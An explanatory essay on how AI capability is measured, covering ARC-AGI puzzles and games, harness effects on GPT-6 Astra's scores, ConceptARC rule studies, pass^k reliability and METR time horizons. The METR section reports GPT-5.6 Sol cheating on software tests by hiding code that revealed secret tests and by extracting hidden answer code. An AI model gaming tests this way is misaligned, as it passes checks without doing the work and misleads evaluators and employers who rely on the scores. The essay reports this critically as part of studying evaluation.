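Reasoning models have largely stopped failing at rare versions of short, simple tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. They also contradict themselves less often about their own examples. This may be partly because writing out intermediate results gives a model more chances to compute. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes research by Mor Geva's group on questions such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" Models readily identified Stevie Wonder, but often in too late a layer to look up his mother in the same pass. A model that first writes "Stevie Wonder" can start the second step in a new pass.

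Other failures have lasted longer. Reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 still did worse when the correct answer was improbable, subtracted the smaller kiwis in a word problem where size was irrelevant, and failed at long puzzles without outside help. It's unclear how far this applies to the leading systems in 2026, because the published retests mostly cover older or smaller models. Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that strange failures have persisted as models have improved, but her main example of an altered task is the kiwi problem from 2024.

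She also connects these failures with models' lack of bodies, drives and engagement with the world. The keyboard cipher, which replaces each letter with the one to its right on a keyboard, comes closest to testing such a connection. McCoy and colleagues chose it in 2023 because people can solve it by looking at a keyboard. The table shows GPT-4's results on 100 sentences.

| Help given in the prompt | Sentences fully correct | Typical number of letter errors |
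|---|---|---|
| A worked example | 0% | 18 |
| The example and the keyboard layout | 1% | 8 |
| The example and the replacement for every letter | 12% | 4 |

Missing information about keyboards caused many of the errors, since supplying it reduced them. McCoy and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 used the layout badly because it had no experience of navigating physical space. But it still got 88% of the sentences wrong when given a complete list of replacements, and using such a list requires no body or sense of space. They also accept that a model could learn the layout from text. GPT-4 had apparently learned some of it that way, because it made fewer errors than the roughly 37 that random guessing would have produced on the letters missing from the worked example.

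None of these studies isolates a lack of grounding as the cause of a failure. That would require giving the same altered tasks to two models that differ only in whether they had learned from images or actions. In a rough comparison from the potemkin study, Qwen2-VL, trained on images as well as text, did worse than the similarly sized text-only Llama 3.3 on all three ways of using a concept. The two models differ in many other respects, so this doesn't show that training on images hurt performance, but it gives no sign that it helped.

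## How models handle tasks they have not seen before

Models have seen many word problems, so changing the numbers in a familiar one does not give them a new kind of task. Tasks that are new in kind are a harder test of whether a model can work something out for itself, but they are difficult to find because so much of what people can think of is already on the internet. The best-known attempt to supply them is a series of puzzles that François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, started in 2019.

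### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a high score on a task is weak evidence that a system is intelligent, because developers can raise the score by building knowledge of the task into the system or by training it on as much data as the task requires.

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using a general ability that would also help them learn other things. We can't infer the same ability from a chess program's skill. In Chollet's view, that skill reflects the intelligence of the researchers who wrote the program, much as the wit of Block's machine belonged to the people who wrote its replies.

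The argument also applies to language models. A model trained on nearly everything people have written could do well on nearly every existing test but badly on whatever its training left out. The model would be brittle because of those gaps in its training, an explanation that doesn't involve senses, bodies or reference.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out how he weights different tasks and levels of skill, his formula is roughly

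intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)].

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond the examples the system learned from. Priors are the part of the solution that the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 0.6 (the numbers are invented). One started with priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6/0.3 = 2. The other started with priors of 0.2 and needed experience of 1, so it scores 0.6/1.2 = 0.5.

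Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, because the exact definitions depend on the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which no general method can find. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, also questions the definition. It accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

### One grid puzzle

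Chollet's practical substitute for the formula was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic ideas about objects, number and geometry. People and machines should therefore start with similar prior knowledge and get the same small amount of experience.

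*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a simple task in which every grid has three rows of three cells, with one grey cell in each row. The grids below follow its rule. Models usually receive such grids as digits that stand for colours. Here 0 is black, 5 is grey, 2 is red, 3 is green and 4 is yellow, and slashes separate the rows.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 0 5 / 0 5 0 / 5 0 0 | 3 3 3 / 4 4 4 / 2 2 2 |
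| Example 2 | 0 0 5 / 0 0 5 / 0 0 5 | 3 3 3 / 3 3 3 / 3 3 3 |
| Test | 5 0 0 / 0 0 5 / 0 5 0 | ? |

Each row's colour depends on where its grey cell is. A grey cell on the right turns the row green, one in the middle turns it yellow, and one on the left turns it red. A solver who had seen only the first example might think that the top row always turns green, the middle row yellow and the bottom row red, but in the second example all three rows turn green. The answer is therefore 2 2 2 / 3 3 3 / 4 4 4.

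*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. This worry applies mainly to high scores, because a low score on simple puzzles that most people can solve would still be informative.

### Three versions of the test

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two further versions. Most of the history below comes from its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

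| Version | What it added | Human results | AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Inferring a rule from a few examples | About 30 seconds per task; 64% average on a public set | About 20% (2020 contest winner) to 88% (preview of o3) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Rules with several steps, and symbols whose meaning the solver must infer | About 300 seconds per task; people could solve every task | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) to 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) |
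| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Games with no instructions | At least two of ten people finished each game | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) to 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The foundation used different sets of tasks for some of these scores, so small differences between them mean little. The scores also measure accuracy, at least in the first two versions, rather than the efficiency in Chollet's definition. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

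No system did well on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark for about five years. The 2020 winner searched through huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered directly did badly, and still did in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. The breakthrough came with reasoning models. OpenAI's preview of o3 scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort, so working at length before answering seems to have made the difference.

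ARC-AGI-3 replaced grid puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Models are told only that they are playing a game and should win. A player has to work out what each key does and what counts as winning, then combine those lessons in later levels. A model that does this is learning from its actions, but only within a game, since its parameters don't change.

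The score depends on how few actions a player needs. For each level, it is

(human actions / AI actions)².

If a person needs 10 actions to complete a level, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that took 100 would score 1%. Later levels count for more. The foundation stops a model after about five times the usual human number of actions, so the slowest permitted success scores around 4%. The score therefore exaggerates the gap between people and a slow but successful model. But the best models at release scored far below 4% overall, so they must have failed to complete most levels.

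The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person finishes them all.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that earlier models repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for famous ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. One model treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and wasted actions testing moves that made sense only in Breakout. This looks like the tendency that led GPT-4 to replace an odd coded message with a likelier sentence.

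### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026, seems to have largely overcome the difficulty models have with unfamiliar tasks. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote the rules of unfamiliar games as logical statements and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, presumably in the runs that produced the higher of its two scores. Nobody appears to have published a better result by early October.

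ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
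| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best run on the Standard harness.

Memory probably explains this. On the Standard harness, Astra is in the position of a person who forgets everything between moves except what they wrote on a notepad. More reasoning helps a lot in that situation because the player has to keep working out the same things, but it hardly matters when the earlier reasoning is kept.

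It can be unclear whether a score reflects the model or the whole system, because some harnesses contain much of the answer. In the foundation's early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built around a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness, which evidently supplied a strategy suited only to certain games. The adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, supplies memory but no advice about games, and it helped across almost the whole test. The model itself therefore seems able to work out the rules, but it cannot use that ability fully without somewhere to keep its work.

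Which score to use depends on the question, but comparisons between models should use the same harness. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats even the written description and images that an agent receives as part of the test, so changing them creates a different test. The fair comparison is on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7% and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. Many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which credits Astra with the adapter's effect as well. Sol also gained from better memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels of a game when it could keep its reasoning, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

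The higher score seems at least as relevant to whether an AI system can cope with something new. People keep their memories when they take tests, and developers can use the adapter's features in their own products. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now shows results from both harnesses and labels them separately.

Neither score settled OpenAI's larger claim. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggesting that people may look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. ARC Prize called Astra a major advance but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It reasoned that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they leave out the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

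### Right answers from the wrong rule

A correct grid doesn't show which rule the model used. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute has studied this with ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles introduced in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). Each puzzle is about one of 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 480 of these puzzles. The researchers asked the models to solve each puzzle and state the rule they had found, and judged whether that rule was the intended one, fitted the examples by accident, or was wrong.

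In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the values that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This gives the right answer for the row 2 5 8, because the middle value, 5, is also the second smallest. But if the row is 5 2 8, Claude's rule still gives 5, when the answer should be 2. In another puzzle, the rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the objects by size and then by the digit that stood for their colour, although those digits were supposed to be arbitrary labels.

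With text input and medium reasoning effort, o3 solved 77% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people. But when o3 could also run Python code, about 27% of its correct answers came with an accidental or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people.

This comparison calls for some caution. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. People also saw pictures while the models received digits, and someone given rows of digits might well notice numerical patterns too. Finally, the rule a model stated may not be the one it used, although in over 90% of the cases checked, the stated rule matched the grid the model produced.

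The results for images were almost the reverse. o3's score fell from 77% to 6% when the same puzzles were shown as pictures, and Claude and Gemini did no better. When o3 could use Python to analyse the pictures, it reached 29%. But it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles, so it often understood the transformation and then failed to draw the result. Models often misjudged even the size of the grid. An earlier study, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023), also found that GPT-4 did substantially worse with images than with text.

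Accuracy therefore overstated the models' ability when they worked from digits and understated it when they worked from pictures. The results also complicate the argument about grounding, because these models had trained on images but still reasoned about space much better from digits than from the pictures that people find natural. Poor perception seems to have been a larger obstacle than a lack of spatial concepts.

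### Using a rule in more than one way

*PotARCin* uses the potemkin study's approach to test whether a model that has inferred a grid rule can use it in five ways. The model has to write the rule as a program, judge whether new pairs of grids follow it, make a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

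On public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, the five models produced the right grid for 63–89% of tasks but passed all five tests for only 21–58%. Part of this drop is expected, since a solver has to succeed five times instead of once. The results for 50 new handmade tasks are more worrying, because no model passed all five tests on more than 8% of them. Writing the rule as a program was the hardest part, with success rates of 6–25%. However, the researchers mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort and didn't measure how often people would pass all five tests.

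They also found that when a model wrote a correct program but gave a wrong answer to another test, the program and the answer agreed only about a fifth of the time. They describe this as models contradicting rules they had stated correctly. The low rate is less striking than it sounds, because a correct program and a wrong answer will nearly always disagree. But it does show that most of these mistakes did not come from consistently applying a slightly different rule.

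In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new tasks, each with a simple rule and ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model they tested, solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%. Someone who understood the rule would presumably get most of the ten right, although the study had no human participants. The models still seem to have learned something general. Tasks that called for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, produced more similar activations in Qwen3.5-27B, even when the tasks looked different. The researchers haven't shown that the model uses this similarity to find its answers.

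### Adaptation or practice

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% to 92.5% in 14 months, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months. These gains may refute the claim that language models can't adapt to novelty. But developers may instead have trained their models for the tests' format, which Chollet said could produce skill at a task without a general ability to adapt.

There is good evidence of such training for the first two versions. The foundation noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the ARC colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The foundation believes that leading models have trained on large numbers of similar tasks, whether or not their developers intended this. A developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the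 successful reasoning, millions of times. Mitchell's group also replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "@", which shouldn't matter to anyone who understands the puzzles, and the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell substantially on both versions.

Mondorf and colleagues showed that more training examples can produce this kind of skill. They trained a network with only 18 million parameters, far fewer than a language model has, on their own tasks. With three examples per task, it solved all ten test grids in 2% of tasks. With 24 examples, it did so in 58%, more than any of the reasoning models, which had seen only three.

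Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to explain away. The foundation published only 25 games and tests models on 55 others, which it made harder and deliberately different. Developers could still have trained Astra on thousands of imitation games in the months after the release, and outsiders can't rule this out without knowing its training data. But even someone who has played hundreds of puzzle games has to work out the rules of a new one, and Astra did so in fewer moves than most people. The strong claim that language models can only repeat what they have seen is therefore very hard to maintain.

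One can still make the weaker claim that models adapt well only to kinds of novelty they have practised. Models that had improved rapidly on grid puzzles scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared. Poor memory and the strict scoring partly explain these low scores, but people needed no practice with the format.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two readings:

- **First scores on a new format.** If Astra did about as well as people on the next version of the test, before any developer had trained on it, that would be strong evidence of general adaptation. Another start near zero followed by a quick rise would suggest practice.
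- **Disguised versions.** Researchers could change the colours, controls and text format of the private games while keeping their rules. A large drop would point to familiarity with the format.
- **Controlled training.** Researchers could train one copy of an open model on ARC-like tasks and another on something else, then give both an unrelated kind of puzzle. If the first copy did better, practice on ARC would have taught it something general.

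The last of these is the most informative because the experiment would measure how far the benefit of practising on old problems extends to new ones. People also become better at new problems this way, so practice and general ability are not really alternatives.

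## How reliable models are over repeated and long tasks

Users can't tell from an average score whether an AI system will do a particular job properly this time. Suppose two systems both score 90%. The first has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task, independent of its other attempts. The second always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest. If both attempt every task eight times, the first succeeds on all eight attempts for about 43% of tasks (0.9⁸), and the second does so for 90%. The second is also easier to work with, because users soon learn which tasks to do themselves.

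### Succeeding every time

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed a measure of this called pass^k. If a system has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, it solves the task k times out of k with probability pᵏ, and

pass^k = average of pᵏ over all tasks.

Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass^k from a limited number of attempts. If a model solves a task in 6 of 8 attempts, there are 28 ways to pick two of the eight, and 15 of those pairs contain only successes. The estimate for k = 2 is therefore 15/28 ≈ 0.54.

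An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ averaged over tasks. It rises with k, while pass^k falls. Pass@k suits tasks where a successful attempt can be identified, such as proofs that software can check. Pass^k is more relevant when every attempt has consequences, as with paying a refund.

τ-bench tests a language model as a customer service agent for an airline or a shop, with another language model playing the customer. The agent has to follow the company's written policies, and software then checks whether the company's database ends up in the correct state. In 2024, agents based on models like GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks. For the shop, their pass^8, the chance of solving the same task in all of eight attempts, was below 25%.

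The leading models of late 2026 still have this problem on harder work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 100 programming tasks, with five attempts at each task. An engineer wrote each task as a request for a change to an existing software project. The typical request was 148 words long, and the engineer's solution typically changed 471 lines.

| Model | Average score, with partial credit | Tasks fully solved at least once | Tasks fully solved all five times |
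|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 36 | 15 |

The difference between the average scores is not statistically significant. Opus 5.5 can solve more of the tasks, but Astra is more likely to solve a task on every attempt. If Opus 5.5 had the same chance on every task, solving 47 tasks at least once would imply about a 12% chance per attempt, and it would almost never succeed five times in a row. It succeeded five times in a row on nine tasks, so it is between the two systems in the opening example.

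The low totals are weak evidence about ordinary programming, because the researchers chose tasks that are difficult for current models. That choice may also have favoured tasks at the edge of the models' ability, where results vary most. Even so, there were 38 tasks that Opus 5.5 could complete, but not reliably.

### Why the same model gives different results

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest study of this variation, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, which has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them. Each model attempted each task five times.

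If a model solves a task in a proportion p of its attempts, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

The consistency score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. All the models scored low. A combined reliability score, which also covered robustness and the accuracy of the models' confidence, improved only a little over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

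The formula makes progress look worse than it is. When a model goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its consistency score drops from 1 to 0. This may partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their approach varies more between attempts.

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so results can vary between runs. The researchers turned off this randomness where developers allowed it, but results still differed. Tiny rounding differences, which can depend on how many other requests a server is handling, may change one token. The agent then reads different text and may choose different next steps. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action on every run but in a different order.

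The researchers also made tools fail with a probability of 20% and, separately, changed the names and formats of data. Most models handled both well. Rewording the instructions affected some models much more, although the newest models generally did a little better than older ones. This is surprising because a failed tool is a real obstacle, while changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan" leaves the task the same. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, so a few may have altered the request, but the result fits the earlier evidence that irrelevant changes can lower a model's score.

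### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation, measures how AI agents' success changes with the length of a task. It pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The agent may finish such a task much faster than a person would.

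The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t))),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β describes how quickly success declines. A typical value of β is 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). With that value, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6 ≈ 1.8.

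A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate one asks for. On its original set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. These two figures determine the whole curve. Success of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so

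β = ln 4 / log₂(289/27) ≈ 0.41.

Success of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. The curve reaches those odds at a length of

t = 289 / 2^(ln 99 / 0.41) ≈ 0.12 minutes,

or about 7 seconds.

Small changes in the assumptions change this estimate a lot. If it were right, nobody could depend on Opus 4.5 for any task that takes a person longer than reading a sentence. With the typical β of 0.6, the 99% horizon would be 86 seconds. If the model failed at a constant rate per minute, as in LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, the horizon would be about 4 minutes.

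METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. For example, if 1 in 100 tasks has a faulty answer key, even a perfect model would score only 99%. The curve may also have the wrong shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily over those lengths, and the extrapolation to 7 seconds crosses that range.

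The 80% figure is more trustworthy because METR had many tasks of about that length. If the model were equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes instead of 27, so many of its failures on short tasks must have had some cause other than length.

### The newest horizons

METR's measurements have become less precise as models have improved. It estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence for an upper limit. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because just five of its 228 tasks take people that long.

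With GPT-5.6 Sol, the problem was cheating. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimated horizon depends on how one scores these attempts:

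| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these a reliable measure of what the model can do, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Cheating is also a reliability problem, because a program that passes the tests without doing the job leaves an employer worse off than an error message would.

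In November 2026, METR released a new version of the measurement with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

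### Paid work

METR's original tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that software scores them automatically, they don't involve working with other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. The *Remote Labor Index*, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in 2025, tests agents on work that clients paid for. It contains 240 freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI.

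An agent gets the client's brief and has to deliver the finished work. Three evaluators compare the result with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether it is at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch in 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with the Claude Cowork harness | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
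| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

The latest scores, which The Decoder reported in 2026, are rising quickly from a very low level. On METR's time-horizon curve, Opus 4.6 has about an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person 12 hours, but it completed only about 4% of freelance projects of roughly that length. The two tests have different standards and also cover different work. Many of the freelance projects call for drawings, video or sound, while METR's tasks mostly call for code. The time a task takes a person is evidently a poor guide to its difficulty for a model across different kinds of work.

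A high score on the index would still not mean that AI could take over a freelancer's job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that projects like these are well defined and fairly self-contained. Someone has already worked out what the client wants, which is often a large part of the job.

### Research and engineering at AI companies

Research is a harder case because often nobody can say in advance what a good result would look like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol did similarly on one of the questions. Two cases is a small sample, and the judges had already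 answered the questions in their own way. NeurIPS also usually rejects about three-quarters of submissions, so rejection alone doesn't show incompetence. Still, the agents could do the engineering, so their difficulty seems to have been judging what would answer the question.

Another METR experiment measured progress on a single problem, training a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers have competed at this for two years, and METR had six AI models try to improve on a recent record, with a budget of up to $10,000 each. The best improvement was about 1.5%. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, but calls this figure very uncertain. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that, by METR's calculation, the agents were better value than people only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. Agents could find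 cheap improvements but got less out of additional money. The people METR interviewed said they had spent most of their own time on ideas that didn't work.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks its agents completed successfully inside the company had needed human intervention. These successes are therefore not comparable with those in METR's tests, where the agent works alone.

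In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that time horizons greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on internal tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about 4 hours, or 15 to 27 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to each task, and someone who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. A gap remains after allowing for this, but its size depends on how much faster that person would be, which is uncertain.

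Unreliable agents can still be useful. METR spent 11 weeks investigating AI research at Anthropic and concluded that AI was responsible for most of a recent acceleration in its progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, much of the acceleration came from people using models as research assistants while staying in control of the work. An agent that fails a tenth of the time can be very helpful to someone who checks its output, as Rabanser and colleagues also argue, but it may be unacceptable if nobody checks.

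### Predicting failure

Checking a model's answers is easier if people know which ones are likely to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested whether models fail where people expect them to in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They gave several families of models problems such as additions and anagrams, and estimated how hard people would find each one. Models failed more often on problems that people expect to be hard, but even on the easiest problems users couldn't trust the answers without checking. Earlier models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while later ones were more likely to give a plausible wrong answer. People asked to check the answers often missed the errors.

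Those models are old, but it is still hard to tell from a task whether a model will manage it. Fithian's result means that a 3-minute job may be about as likely to go wrong as a 30-minute one. Improvement over time seems easier to predict. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI handled over 6,000 text-based work tasks. They found that models mostly improve gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. An employer can therefore expect some warning before AI becomes good at a type of work, even if the result of a particular attempt is hard to predict.

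Models could also help by reporting when they are likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent how confident it was after it finished a task, then measured the calibration and discrimination of these reports. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Its discrimination is good if it reports more confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has perfect calibration, but its reports don't help users decide which results to check.

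Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So a model may accurately estimate how often it fails without being able to tell which attempts failed. Calibration looked worse when the researchers included the faulty airline tasks, because some agents that were rightly confident were marked wrong due to errors in the answer key, which made them appear overconfident.

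### Whether missing grounding is the cause

A lack of grounding does not explain inconsistency very well. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same parameters, and the same lack of a body, when it solved a programming task as when it failed. A critic could reply that a system with a shallow grasp of a task succeeds only when it is lucky. That is possible, but a careless person who understands a job also succeeds only some of the time. Missing grounding is a more plausible explanation for tasks that a model never solves. Perception may well matter for animations or architectural drawings, given how badly models reasoned about puzzles shown as pictures, but it is less likely to be the problem in repairing a database engine.

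Memory and context explain some failures. GPT-6 Astra did far better at unfamiliar games when its harness preserved its earlier reasoning. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) analysed why agents fail on τ-bench, where they have to apply a company's rules over a long conversation. It proposes having other models reword the input before the agent acts. Rewording gives the agent no new contact with customers or aeroplanes, so it can help only if the agent had trouble using information already available to it.

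Training probably explains much of the weakness in judgement, because reinforcement learning works best on answers that are easy to check, and nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction is good. This gives some support to Silver and Sutton's view that systems need to learn from the consequences of what they do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced time horizons, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Models had feedback when they made these gains, although they had no bodies.

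We also know little about how reliable people are on the same tasks. METR's human times come only from successful attempts, so they leave out the people who failed. Pass^k is hard to measure for a person, because someone who has solved a problem once will remember the solution. In the Remote Labor Index, the professional's work is the standard, so it passes by definition. Researchers could hire a second professional for each project and give the work to the same evaluators. Some of it would surely fail, and until someone measures how much, we can't say how far a 16% automation rate is below what clients get from people.

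## Whether broad but uneven ability counts as general intelligence

The leading models of 2026 can solve research-level mathematics problems but fail most of the freelance projects that clients once paid professionals to do. Whether such uneven ability counts as general intelligence depends on the definition. People disagree about which abilities count and whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

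### Levels of AGI

Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technology. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do nearly any job that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularised the term for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. This is still the usual informal test, but it doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

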